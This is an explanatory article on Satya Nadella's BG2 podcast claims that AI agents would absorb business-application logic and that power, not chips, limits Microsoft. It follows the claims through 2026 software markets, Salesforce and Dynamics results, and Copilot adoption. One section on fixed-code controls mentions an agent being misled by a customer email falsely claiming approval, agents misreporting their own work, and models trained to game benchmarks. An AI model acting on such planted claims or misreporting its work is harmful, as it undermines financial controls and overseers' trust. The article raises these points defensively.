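# Satya Nadella's BG2 podcast claims about AI agents, business software and data-centre power

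## What did Nadella say on the two podcast episodes?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, was a guest on BG2, a podcast about technology and investing, in December 2024 and October 2025. The business press kept repeating one remark from each episode. In the first, he said business applications would probably "collapse" as AI agents took over their logic. In the second, he said Microsoft had AI chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

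Two investors, Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley, host the show. Gerstner runs the investment firm Altimeter, as TelecomLive's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on 'new' challeneges in AI* (2025) noted, and Gurley made his name at the venture capital firm Benchmark. All the speakers had a financial interest in the subject. Microsoft sells business applications (Dynamics), office software (Microsoft 365) and computing by the hour through its cloud service, Azure. It also sells agents for its own applications. ERP Today's *Microsoft CEO* described one that tracks suppliers and responds to delays, and others for customer-service teams. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Gerstner put its investment at $13 billion to $14 billion in the October 2025 episode, BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*. Gerstner holds OpenAI shares too. When he asked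 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could commit $1.4 trillion to computing, Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares, and Gerstner later described himself as "a buyer, not a seller".

The prediction that agents will take over business software suits Microsoft because it sells agents, and a cloud company can comfortably report a shortage of computing to its shareholders. These interests are a reason to check both claims, but hardly a reason to dismiss them. The first claim also goes against Microsoft's interests, because the company sells the business applications that agents would take over.

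A business application is software that runs a company function such as sales, accounting or personnel. Most companies now rent these applications over the internet, which is called software as a service (SaaS), and usually pay a fee for each user. Each paid licence is called a seat. An application has a back end, chiefly a database, on which it performs four basic operations: create, read, update and delete (CRUD). If the company treats that database as the authoritative version of its data, it is a system of record. The business logic sits between the database and the screens that users see, and consists of the rules that the application applies to the data, such as who must approve a discount. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. Nadella predicted which of these parts agents would take over, and in what order.

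### December 2024: business applications

The first episode came out in the week of 9 December 2024. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024), a Fortune article of 19 December, placed it in the previous week. Wallstreetcn had published the whole conversation by 16 December in *Microsoft CEO Nadella's latest 20,000-word insight* (2024). That text was translated from English into Chinese and back, so it follows the order of the talk well but is unreliable on wording. Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* is much closer to what Nadella said.

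Agents first came up when Gurley asked whether one company's agent would be allowed to act inside another company's application. Nadella thought the answer was unclear for consumers. He expected businesses to use licensed interfaces, like the connectors they already buy to reach data in SAP, the German business-software system. When he used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at work, it already had connectors to Adobe, SAP and Microsoft's own customer database. He said that few people in a company open its business applications, but an assistant can now query them for anyone.

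About forty minutes in, Gurley turned to Copilot. Marc Benioff, head of the rival software company Salesforce, had been comparing it to Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that once offered help in Microsoft Office. Gurley asked whether adding an assistant to existing products was the wrong approach, and whether a product designed around AI from the start would need Excel or most of the fields in a customer database.

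Nadella began with Dynamics. He said "the notion that business applications exist" is "probably where they'll all collapse" in the agent era, because they are "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic" and the logic was "all going to these agents". The agents would not be tied to one back end and would update several databases at once. The business logic would sit in what he called the AI tier, more commonly known as the agent layer, where agents apply it across databases. Once all the logic was there, he said, "people will start replacing the back ends".

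In the discount example, the approval rule now sits inside the sales application and governs that application's records. On Nadella's account, an agent would hold the rule, read the customer's history from the sales database and the margin from the accounting database, and write the result to both. The sales application would then only store records, and a company could replace it with a cheaper one. Replacing back ends therefore depends on first moving the rules into agents, but a company could move the rules and keep its existing back ends.

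Nadella's famous sentence starts with a notion and ends with the applications themselves, so it is hard to say exactly what he meant would collapse. He said "probably" and gave no timeframe, although *Microsoft CEO* (Fisher, 2024), a report for the trade site CX Today, quoted an investor who doubted that the timeframe was realistic.

He was more definite about Microsoft's own products. Fisher reported him saying that the company would work "aggressively" to collapse the back ends of Dynamics, because customers were asking for business applications built around AI. According to Wallstreetcn's text, he claimed a high win rate for Dynamics contracts and said the point applied to finance and operations as well as customer records. Earlier in the conversation, he said 10 to 15 agents were already working in Dynamics on jobs such as writing to vendors and adjusting inventory.

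Nadella then answered Gurley's question about Excel, mostly in Excel's favour. He was excited by Excel combined with Python, a programming language, in the way he had been by Copilot on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. He said that using Excel with Copilot was "like having a data analyst" that plans and carries out an analysis, using the grid as a scratchpad. He allowed that an AI might one day "generate all of Excel", and that "there will be disruption". For its office software, Microsoft planned to make Copilot the "organizing layer" through which people reach agents, including those inside Word and Excel. Fisher observed that this describes applications changing more than disappearing.

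Nadella did not say "SaaS is dead", though people later summarised his answer that way and attributed the slogan to him. He was talking about where the business rules are kept, while SaaS is a way of delivering and charging for software. An agent that a company rents by subscription is also SaaS. In the same interview he expected software companies to license access to agents, and he said that network effects, the advantage a product gains as more people use it, would lie with applications rather than with AI models. Neither remark fits a prediction that SaaS will die. The slogan has some basis, though, because a vendor that loses its logic to an agent and then its database to a competitor has very little left to sell.

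Some early coverage made Nadella's claim sound stronger than it was. Windows Central reproduced a Reddit headline that put his sentences out of order. The headline opened with his vow to "collapse it all", which he had made about Dynamics, then gave the Excel question, then the line about the notion that applications exist, without the word "business". The poster added "RIP to all software related jobs". Outlook Business' *Satya Nadella Reveals 'How AI Agents Will Disrupt SaaS Models'* described AI as consuming SaaS and put a paraphrase of his answer in quotation marks. *Nadella Touts Agents And That's Big Win for Benioff, Salesforce* (Evans, 2025) was closer to the original, saying that business applications would lose much of their functionality to agents.

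### December 2024: power

Nadella made half of the power claim in the first episode, though it is usually dated to the second. About a quarter of an hour after the exchange on Excel, Gerstner brought up capital spending, which he said had gone from $20 billion in 2020 to perhaps $70 billion by 2025. Nadella replied that a data-centre building lasts about 20 years and the equipment in it about six, so it makes sense to buy some chips every year rather than make one huge purchase. He said ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 had disrupted that pattern because nobody had planned for the demand, and Microsoft had filled the gap by renting AI computing from outside suppliers such as CoreWeave.

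Gerstner asked whether Microsoft was still short of supply. In the version that Confino printed, Nadella answered, "I am power [constrained], yes, I'm not chip-supply constrained". He was saying that a shortage of power, rather than chips, now kept Microsoft from serving all the demand for computing that customers would pay for. The chips were GPUs, on which most AI models are trained and run. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in 2024, more than twice as many as the next customer.

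He then said that Microsoft had been constrained in 2024, that he was optimistic about the first half of 2025, and that after that "we'll be in better shape going into 2026". The longest English version of this forecast, in The Motley Fool's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Said Something That Could Be Terrible News* (2025), ends with him adding that the company had "good line of sight". He presented the forecast as something Microsoft had already told investors, and it had. In a transcript Microsoft published, the analyst Keith Weiss reminded Amy Hood, the company's finance chief, that after the June quarter she had talked about supply increasing in the back half of the year.

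Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June, which is why Nadella could call the first half of 2025 "the rest of our fiscal year". His "2026" probably means the year starting in January 2026, since he had just been speaking in calendar years, but it could mean fiscal 2026, which began on 1 July 2025. "Better shape" is vaguer still. It implies some relief but leaves unclear how much, and whether it would be in chips, power or both.

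Nadella's remarks about power got little attention at the time. Wallstreetcn's text omits them. The Motley Fool worried mainly about what a customer with enough chips meant for Nvidia's sales, and saw the remarks about power as a reason to look at natural-gas shares.

### October 2025: chips and warm shells

BG2 released the second episode on 31 October 2025. Gerstner hosted it alone, with Nadella and Altman as guests, and said Microsoft's quarterly results had come out the day before. Altman left after about half an hour, so he was still there for the discussion of data-centre power, which starts at about the eighteenth minute.

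Gerstner had asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the risk of a computing glut, and Huang had called it virtually non-existent for the next two to three years. Nadella said that cycles of supply and demand were impossible to predict, but that the biggest issue was "not a compute glut, but it's power", together with "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". He said a company that fails at this may end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and added, "that is my problem today". He had no problem with the supply of chips, but he lacked "warm shells to plug into".

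A warm shell is a finished building with power and cooling in place, ready for servers. (The machine-made transcript of the episode has "bills" for "builds"; Techzine's *Satya Nadella* has the right word, and Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) and TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* bear out the lines about the shells.)

Nadella first said that a company "may" have idle chips, then said in the next sentence that Microsoft did. He did not say how many there were, where they were or how long the problem would last. Redmondmag supposed that he meant sites in Wisconsin and Ohio where Microsoft had paused construction. He was describing Microsoft's position on one day in October 2025, and his only forecast in the passage was that more constraints of some kind would turn up and that the path would not be "linear".

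Nadella's complaint is also as much about buildings as electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity to install all* mentions only electricity in its headline, but a region can have spare power and no finished data centre near it, which would also leave his chips in the warehouse. Notebookcheck confused the two episodes, attributing the 2024 phrase "not chip supply constrained" to the 2025 conversation.

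Altman was less sure than Huang about the glut. He said one would come "for sure", but it might be in two to three years or in five to six. He also said a cheap new source of energy could badly hurt people who had signed long contracts for existing sources.

After Altman left, Gerstner returned to the shortage. The day before, Hood had told investors that Microsoft had been short of power and infrastructure for many quarters, and that she had expected to catch up but demand had kept growing. Azure had grown 39% in the quarter. Gerstner suggested that it could have grown 41% or 42% with more computing capacity to sell, and Nadella agreed: "we're not demand-constrained, we're supply-constrained". But some of the shortage was Microsoft's own choice. It had turned down some of OpenAI's demand because a dedicated site of several gigawatts for training models made sense for OpenAI but not for Azure,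 and it was reserving capacity for its own Copilot products. Nadella was also wary of installing a large batch of one generation of Nvidia chips just as the next reached full production.

Near the end, Gerstner played the 2024 clip of the software claim, in which the words "business applications" are clearly audible. He pointed out that listed software companies had market values of about 5.2 times their expected revenue for the next year, compared with a ten-year average of seven. Nadella recast his remark as a point about the architecture of applications.

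Between them the two episodes contain five claims that later events can test. Only the fourth came with a date.

| Claim | Episode | Date attached |
|---|---|---|
| Business logic moves from applications to AI agents | December 2024 | None beyond "the agent era" |
| Companies then replace the back ends | December 2024 | None; depends on the first claim |
| Microsoft does this to its own applications | December 2024 | None; he described it as under way |
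| Microsoft's capacity shortage eases | December 2024 | Yes: optimism for the first half of 2025, "better shape" going into 2026 |
| Powered buildings, not chips, are the limit | Power in December 2024, warm shells in October 2025 | None; a statement about the present |

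## How would agents replace business applications, and does the argument hold?

Vendors sell the three parts of a business application (the database, the business logic and the screens) as one product, so a company that wants a vendor's business logic also gets its database and screens. Most large companies rent applications from many vendors, and employees move information between the applications by hand.

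Bryan Goode, a Microsoft vice-president, calls the time employees lose switching between applications a "toggle tax". Goode (2026), in *Microsoft VP*, cited Harvard Business Review research that found employees switch about 1,200 times a day and spend nearly 9% of the working week finding their place again. The problem seems real, though Microsoft sells agents as the solution.

Nadella argues that agents will take over the business rules in applications, work across several databases, and leave people with less use for each application's screen. The application would then be only a store of records, which a company could replace with a cheaper one. The first three steps are mostly engineering questions. The fourth, replacing the application, is the weakest step and a prediction about what companies will choose to buy.

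### One discount, with and without an agent

Suppose a salesperson wants to give a customer 18% off a $100,000 order, and company policy requires a manager's approval for any discount above 15%. The customer record is in the sales system. The accounting system shows that the customer has a $100,000 credit limit and already owes $30,000.

Without an agent, the salesperson enters the discount in the sales application, which stops the quote and sends it to the manager. The manager, who can see the customer's history but not its debts, approves it. Someone then enters the order in the accounting application, where a second rule rejects it because the discounted order of $82,000 would raise the customer's debt to $112,000. The salesperson has to reopen a deal that the customer thought was settled.

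With an agent, the salesperson types the request into a chat window. The agent reads the customer record and the credit position together, finds the $12,000 excess before anyone has approved anything, and suggests a $12,000 deposit or a delivery in two parts. After the salesperson picks one, the agent sends the manager a short case for the discount with the figures attached. If the manager agrees, the agent enters the order in both systems without anyone having opened either application.

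The agent did better because it could access both databases at once. Nadella's argument holds up best on this point, though the agent needed both databases to exist.

People will still need screens of some kind. Agents are best established in coding, and Microsoft has had to build new screens for that work. In June 2026, Nadella said on a joint episode of the podcasts No Priors and Latent Space that a programmer running a hundred agent sessions could not keep track of them through chat alone, so the company was rebuilding the programmer's workspace. A manager with forty discounts to approve would probably want to see them in a list, though the list wouldn't have to come from the sales system's vendor.

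### What has to stay in fixed code

The agent in the example used judgment when it suggested a deposit. Other parts of the job allow no judgment and belong in ordinary code, which gives the same result every time.

A company could write the 15% rule into the agent's instructions, and the agent would nearly always follow it, but a financial control should be more reliable than that. An email from the customer claiming that the manager has already agreed might mislead the agent. It is safer for the sales system to refuse any discount above 15% unless it holds a record of the manager's approval, so that the agent can request approval but cannot grant it. Similarly, the databases themselves should restrict the agent to the accounts that the salesperson may see.

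The company also needs an audit trail, a record of who did what and on whose authority. Nadella told Latent Space that if agents worked through the night with his delegated authority, and even his identity, he would have to ask, "Did I do this work?" An auditor will likewise ask whether a person or an agent gave the discount. The system should log this automatically, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong.

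Updates are harder. Suppose the agent enters the $82,000 order in the sales system, but the accounting system goes offline before the agent can update it. The sales system shows a finished deal, while accounting still shows $70,000 of unused credit, which another salesperson could promise to the same customer that afternoon. Within one database, a transaction prevents this by ensuring that either every change takes effect or none does. Two vendors' systems rarely share a transaction, so some other program has to track both changes and reverse the first if the second fails.

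theCUBE Research's *Nadella's sacrifice* rests much of its case against Nadella on this point. If agents talked directly to the databases of hundreds of applications, each with its own vocabulary, the result would be a "Tower of Babel" that nobody governed. The analysis concludes that his claim fails for software that many people share and works for software that one person uses at a time, above all Microsoft's own Office. Office file formats are open, so an agent can create a spreadsheet without going through Excel. The file then plays the part of the database and Excel becomes the application that a customer could do without. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work from the AI company Anthropic, already works in this way.

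That distinction is useful but slightly too simple. Most documents in a large company are eventually shared, and permissions and version history then matter for them too.

theCUBE Research is right that the fixed rules have to exist somewhere, but they don't have to stay inside the application that the vendor sold. A company could keep its 15% check in a shared layer that serves the sales system, the accounting system and every agent, which is close to what the analysis itself proposes. The rule would then have left the application without going into an AI model. Nadella's 2024 phrase about logic "going to these agents" covered both possibilities, and much of the later disagreement comes from the difference between them.

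### How reliable would the agent have to be?

The discount might take 20 steps, counting every lookup, calculation, message and entry. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A company that handles 1,000 of these discounts a month would see about 180 go wrong. To get 99% of the discounts right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

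This arithmetic underestimates a well-designed system because it leaves out checking. If fixed code catches nine errors in ten and the agent then corrects them, the failure rate per step falls to about 0.1%, and the agent completes about 98% of the discounts correctly. So a company can get much of the reliability it needs from the code around the model. Failures also differ in severity. An agent that stops to ask for help wastes some time, while one that enters the wrong credit limit may lose the company money.

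Customers complained in the summer of 2025 that Microsoft's Copilot had too many bugs and handled spreadsheets and presentations poorly, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, drawing on a report in The Information. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president and now the head of Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, and Copilot went from relying on OpenAI alone to using models from more than one company.

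In June 2026 Nadella told Latent Space that the team behind Azure's network, which deals with more than 500 fibre operators, had built an agent called Miles to handle the emails and repairs. He said the team was asking for more AI computing instead of more staff. Chasing repairs across many outside companies is fairly close to ordinary business work. But the example comes from the company selling the technology, and Nadella gave no error rate.

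He also gave little weight to public benchmarks, arguing that developers can train models to score highly on all of them. He wanted each company to build private tests from its own work and to check that it could swap one model for another and keep improving. For the discount, the company would replay old requests whose correct outcome it already knows. An agent would have to pass about 300 of these tests in a row before the company could be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time.

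### Does moving the rules make the database replaceable?

If the agent is reliable enough and the company has moved its discount rules out of the sales application, there is a reasonable case that the company will replace the database next. The rules and screens were a large part of what it was paying for, and changing vendors used to mean retraining every user. Staff who deal only with an agent may hardly notice a new database. Coding agents should also make it cheaper to convert the old records.

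Nadella himself has since given one of the best arguments against this. Every application has a data model, which defines what records exist and how they relate, such as which payment settles which invoice. He told Latent Space that these models were robust and that he saw no reason to reinvent them: "my general ledger better be a general ledger". A company's reports, tax filings and links to other software all depend on that structure, and they still would after the discount rule moved. The move may even tie the company more closely to the old database, because the rule now refers to particular fields in it.

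Nadella said companies should buy software if building and maintaining their own would cost more. Maintenance includes repairing the security flaws that AI now finds, and the coding agents that make the repairs cost money to run. One of his interviewers had seen teams so excited by agents that they told their software vendors they were leaving. The interviewer expected some to come back within six to nine months. Nadella thought the industry would need a full budget cycle to find out.

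Agents can also make a database more useful. Microsoft's Work IQ gives agents access to the emails, meetings and documents stored beneath Microsoft 365. Nadella gave the example of an agent that reads the transcripts of last week's design meetings and plans the code changes that follow from them. Previously, he said, only Microsoft's own applications could use this data, and he expected agents to use it perhaps more than people do. A vendor whose data is used that much is in a stronger position than his 2024 argument implied.

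Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were more confident still. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September 2026, they rejected talk of a "SaaSpocalypse", the idea that AI will wipe out software companies. The headline of Kelly's (2026) report, *‘It’s going to make software so much better’*, refers to AI. Benioff argued, according to theCUBE Research, that a trillion-dollar software industry can now compete for $13 trillion of spending on human labour. For example, an agent that resolves a customer's complaint does work for which the company would otherwise pay wages.

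That may well be true of the industry as a whole without helping Salesforce. An AI company could sell the agent and leave Salesforce with only the customer records. Huang sells the chips that agents run on, so he does well whichever company sells the agents.

Two Microsoft executives then gave rather different accounts within a week. On 26 September Goode argued that the value of business software had always been in the data, governance and business rules underneath, not in the interface. Four days later, *‘Agents are very harsh customers’* (Bishop, 2026) reported Lamanna's view that most business software will end up running behind agents, where applications will have less pricing power and less loyal customers. This is the best reply to Benioff and Huang, because it accepts that the applications survive. People who have spent years learning an application will put up with a price rise to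 avoid learning another, but vendors lose that protection when an agent uses the software instead.

Both can be right about different products. An agent could compare several services each time it needs to scan a receipt or book travel, and pick the cheapest, but it can't switch general ledgers each time because that would mean moving years of records. Lamanna's warning therefore applies most to applications that can be replaced without such a move, and much less to systems of record.

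A vendor can also block agents or charge them for access. Bishop noted that when Lamanna spoke, Amazon was stopping a Meta agent from shopping on its site. Bill Gurley raised the same problem on BG2 in 2024, and Nadella expected businesses to settle it with licences. Controlling access would protect a vendor's prices for a while, but Nadella told Latent Space that customers would have very little tolerance for inflexible vendors. A company that cannot use its own records through its chosen agent has a new reason to move those records elsewhere.

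### How Nadella's position changed

Nadella repeated the claim in differing versions during the first half of 2025. Around the start of the year, he told an audience in Bengaluru that an agent would "orchestrate across multiple SaaS applications", according to Outlook Business. This assumes the applications still exist. By May he was going further than he had on BG2, dropping both the "probably" and the restriction to business applications. *Microsoft CEO just killed 99% of SaaS companies* (Baumann, 2025) and Forward Future's *The Age of the Agent* both quoted him as saying that "the application layer is going to collapse down into agents".

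When Brad Gerstner played him the old clip in October 2025, Nadella said his point had been about architecture. He told BG2 that vendors had built the data, logic and user interface "all tightly coupled", and that AI required them to be separated, with the agent tier replacing the old logic tier. This clarified the first half of his 2024 claim but left out the second half, about replacing back ends.

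He then narrowed the claim to certain products. A vendor with high average revenue per user (ARPU) and low usage had "a little bit of a problem", he said, whereas Microsoft 365 was the exact opposite. He reasoned that people use Outlook, Teams and Excel all day and so create a lot of data that agents need for context. The low price also matters, since a customer saves little by cancelling a cheap product that everyone uses. An expensive application that few people open is easier to replace, because an agent can fetch what they need from it.

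The test is convenient for Microsoft, and it has a flaw. A general ledger is expensive and few employees open it, yet it is among the last things a company would replace, as Nadella implied the following June. How often people open an application is a fair guide to how much they would miss its screen, but a much worse guide to how much the company depends on its records. The test is therefore better at predicting how many seats a vendor can sell than whether its database will survive.

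In the same conversation, he gave applications the new job of choosing which AI model to use for each task, since every request costs money. GitHub Copilot already did this, picking a model for each prompt based on earlier results. This is a kind of logic, and in his account it belongs to the application. The following month, according to theCUBE Research, he described on the Dwarkesh podcast an army of agents that would each need an Office licence, so agents would create demand for applications.

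By June 2026 Nadella had reversed himself on back ends. Asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* whether software was dead, he said "software is alive" and that vendors needed to rebuild what they had for agents. In the Latent Space interview, where he defended the general ledger, he went further and said he wanted to keep much of the existing logic as well. His example was Power BI, Microsoft's program for making dashboards, where someone has already defined each measure and he wanted agents to be able to use those definitions. Vendors would have to "unbundle these things and rebundle in new ways".

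His essay of 8 October 2026, "The Infinite SaaS Factory", completed the change. *La fábrica infinita de SaaS* (Muñoz, 2026), a Spanish newsletter article on product strategy, summarised the essay as dividing software in two. In one part, AI has made code so cheap that every team can generate its own screens and discard them after use. In the other, the data, business rules, permissions and security stay in one central system. Muñoz gave the example of a bank with 50,000 employees, which would not want 10,000 small applications running without access controls or an audit trail.

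In 2024 Nadella said the rules would move up to the agents and companies would replace the databases underneath. In the essay, he says the rules will stay with the data and companies will replace the screens. He has nearly reversed his original claim on those two points, and the new version fits the discount example much better. He still says that the three parts of an application will separate and that agents will work across them.

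This may not comfort other vendors much. Muñoz thought Microsoft wanted to own the central system. If so, software companies would lose their users to agents while the owners of that system threatened to absorb the rest of their business. A company that moved its records into Microsoft's system would still be replacing its back ends, much as Nadella predicted, but the reason would be control over data and permissions rather than the loss of their logic to agents.

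## What has happened to business software companies since?

If agents were replacing business applications, the vendors' accounts would show it. Customers would leave when their contracts ended, or renew for fewer seats or at a lower price, and some would move their records into another company's database. Revenue would fall, but only after a delay. A vendor's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, should weaken sooner.

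Share prices are weaker evidence because they can fall before any of this happens. At seven times expected revenue, the ten-year average Gerstner quoted on BG2, a company that expects $10 billion of revenue is worth $70 billion. At the October 2025 multiple of 5.2, it is worth $52 billion. Its investors have lost about 26%, although the company has lost no customers and its expected revenue has not changed. The investors who sold may turn out to be right about 2030, but they were acting on a forecast.

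### The 2026 sell-off and recovery

Microsoft's shares peaked on 28 October 2025, three days before BG2 released Nadella's second episode, and had fallen 34% by 27 March 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, called the company a prominent victim of the "SaaSpocalypse", a sell-off he traced to January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Microsoft's slide had started about three months earlier, so Cowork cannot have caused all of it.

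Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications more cheaply, Reuters reported in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Nadella's prediction was different because it did not depend on customers writing their own software.

The worst day came in late January, when Microsoft lost 10% of its market value, or $357 billion, the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history. Kahn counted it as part of the software rout, but a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *Microsoft and Software Survival* linked it to that week's results, which showed record AI spending and slower cloud growth. Both explanations are probably partly right.

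The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April. Kahn put the eventual loss across technology shares at more than $2 trillion. A recovery began in late June, and the index then had its best quarter since the spring of 2020. By 6 October it was at its highest level since November 2025 and up 5% for the year. A week later, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that one software fund had gained 41% since April.

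Most of the recovery also came from a change in expectations. An index that loses 26% has to rise 35% to recover fully. Jose reported that analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. That raises expected earnings by only about 6%. The rest of the rise came from investors paying more for each dollar of those earnings.

The index is also only a rough guide to business applications. The security companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks made some of the year's biggest gains, with their shares more than doubling as customers spent heavily on protection in the age of AI. Comparisons with chip shares have also been unstable. In early October an index of chipmakers was up 87.5% for the year. By 26 November chip and software shares had performed about equally, according to Herbert (2026) in *Software shares survive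 the AI retreat*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan.

Stratechery had argued in February that lower valuations were justified even though it expected most companies to keep buying software. AI lets every vendor write far more code, so each can move into neighbouring markets, while customers want to spend less on software so that they can pay for AI. Vendors would then have to take business from one another, and a company can lose much of its value this way even if no customer replaces an application with an agent.

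### Salesforce's results

Salesforce is a good company to check because its main product is a customer database, one of the applications Nadella had in mind. The 2025 figures in this table come from Salesforce (2025), and the 2026 figures from Eastmoney's *Salesforce* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing. The 2024 figures are calculated backwards from the growth rates Salesforce reported a year later.

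| Quarter ending 31 October | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $9.4 billion | $10.3 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Backlog due within 12 months | about $26.5 billion | $29.4 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Backlog due later | about $26.6 billion | $30.1 billion | $31.7 billion |

All three measures have grown since Nadella's first appearance on BG2. Salesforce's revenue rose 13% in the latest quarter, but Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) attributes $470 million of that revenue to Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought in November 2025. Without Informatica, revenue grew between 8% and 9%, about the same as the year before, which is slow for a technology company but not a collapse.

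The last row of the table is less favourable for Salesforce. Backlog due after the next 12 months grew by about 13% in the year to October 2025 but by only 5% in the following year. Benioff told analysts that Salesforce had "extended contract duration across all segments", which should have made this part of the backlog grow faster. The longer contracts may be too recent to have had much effect, or some customers may have become less willing to commit years ahead.

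Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Benioff also called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable". The shares still fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 2 December, because Salesforce forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter and analysts had hoped for more. Much of the apparent slowdown from 13% arises because Salesforce will have owned Informatica for most of both quarters being compared, so the acquisition will add less to growth.

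Agents are still a small part of Salesforce's business. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) put yearly revenue from Agentforce, the company's agent product, and Data 360, which organises customer data, at about $3.9 billion combined. That is roughly 8% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year, and some of it has little to do with agents. But use is rising quickly, with the company's AI agents and features handling 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period.

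Alongside its results, Salesforce launched a plug-in called ChatGPTforce, which lets salespeople update the company's sales records by talking to ChatGPT. It already had similar connections to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Wheatley quoted a Salesforce executive who said that customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls "carry through". People can therefore stop opening the application while its rules and database keep working underneath, which is half of what Nadella predicted in 2024. Salesforce has also been expanding into neighbouring markets, much as Stratechery expected, through deals worth about $12 billion for two customer-service companies and a marketing company.

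### Has Microsoft collapsed Dynamics 365?

Microsoft still sells Dynamics, the applications whose back ends Nadella had promised to collapse. Its revenue from Dynamics products rose 24%, from $1.91 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $2.37 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026).

Growth has slowed, however. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows quarterly growth in Dynamics 365, the cloud version, of between 18% and 22% from July 2025 to March 2026, then 13% in the quarter to June. On that quarter's results call (Microsoft, 2026), Amy Hood said that new contracts for finance and operations software were still healthy, but that sales of customer databases were slowing and taking longer to complete. This fits the argument that a general ledger is among the last things a company would replace. It would also fit customers delaying a purchase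 until they know what agents can do, or buying from a competitor.

The 13% was the last growth figure Microsoft published for Dynamics 365 alone. In September 2026 it merged the product with its healthcare software and LinkedIn's recruiting and sales tools into a new reporting line, Industry solutions cloud. Nadella explained that Microsoft's business was "no longer about building or selling one app or service". The new line grew 10% in the following quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, but outsiders can no longer tell how much of that came from Dynamics.

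Microsoft has changed how people and agents use Dynamics 365. By July, agents could take more than 650,000 actions in it, subject to the same rules, permissions and audit trails as a human user. In October, Nadella went further and told investors that Microsoft was "bringing the business logic and capabilities of Dynamics 365 directly into Copilot", according to *Microsoft Corporation*, a transcript of the call. The change consisted of 30 new Copilot skills that let people use Dynamics functions without leaving Copilot. Although Nadella's description sounds very like his 2024 promise, the database and most of the rules apparently remain where they were.

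### How many people and companies use the agents?

Copilot is meant to be the place where people work with agents, but few Microsoft customers were paying for it at the start of 2026. In February, Stratechery put the number of paying users at 15 million. By May there were 20 million, which Kahn described as less than 4.5% of the 450 million people who use Microsoft 365. At the end of June there were more than 30 million, or between 6% and 7% of Microsoft 365 users.

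The number of paid seats therefore doubled in about half a year, from a low base. Large orders helped, including one from NHS England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff. Microsoft says that Copilot saved staff in an earlier trial an average of 43 minutes each a day. Nadella also said that people now used Copilot about as much each week as Outlook and Teams. Even so, more than nine in ten Microsoft 365 users had no paid Copilot seat in the middle of 2026, so an agent layer can't yet have replaced most office workers' applications.

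Nadella gave a much larger number at Microsoft's Ignite conference on 17 November: "We already have 50 million agents in Agent 365." Agent 365 is a service for registering and supervising a company's agents, including those built with technology from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (Duprey, 2026) traced the figure to the October results call, where Nadella said the agents were "in the registry". The registry held nearly 40 million agents in July.

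The 50 million are therefore registrations, and many of the agents are not Microsoft's. The total doesn't measure how many run every day, do useful work or have taken over part of an application. Microsoft had audited 7.6 billion agent activities by October. If the two counts cover the same agents, that is about 150 activities per agent, and a single activity may be very small. Goode, the Microsoft vice-president, was fairly frank about adoption. He cited a McKinsey finding that 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents but only 39% reported any effect on earnings, and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

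### Coding tools

Agents have displaced software most clearly in programming. For decades programmers have written, run and corrected code in an editor, often called an integrated development environment (IDE). When GitHub Copilot began in 2021, it suggested the next few lines inside the editor. The start-up Cursor then built an editor around an agent that could make larger changes, and Microsoft matched it.

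In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes whole programs from a description. Programmers run it from the command line, a plain text window. Nadella admitted in November 2026 that Microsoft had no quick answer. He told the Pragmatic Engineer podcast that within about six months the editor "kind of faded away". His lesson for anyone who makes software was "Don't be in love with what you built" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). He thought the editor might return in another form.

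This is a striking claim from the owner of a leading editor, and Kahn agreed that first Cursor and then Claude Code had replaced GitHub Copilot as the leading assistant. But "faded" is imprecise, because GitHub Copilot had 50 million users in July 2026 and Nadella reported strong growth in its revenue after Microsoft began charging for use.

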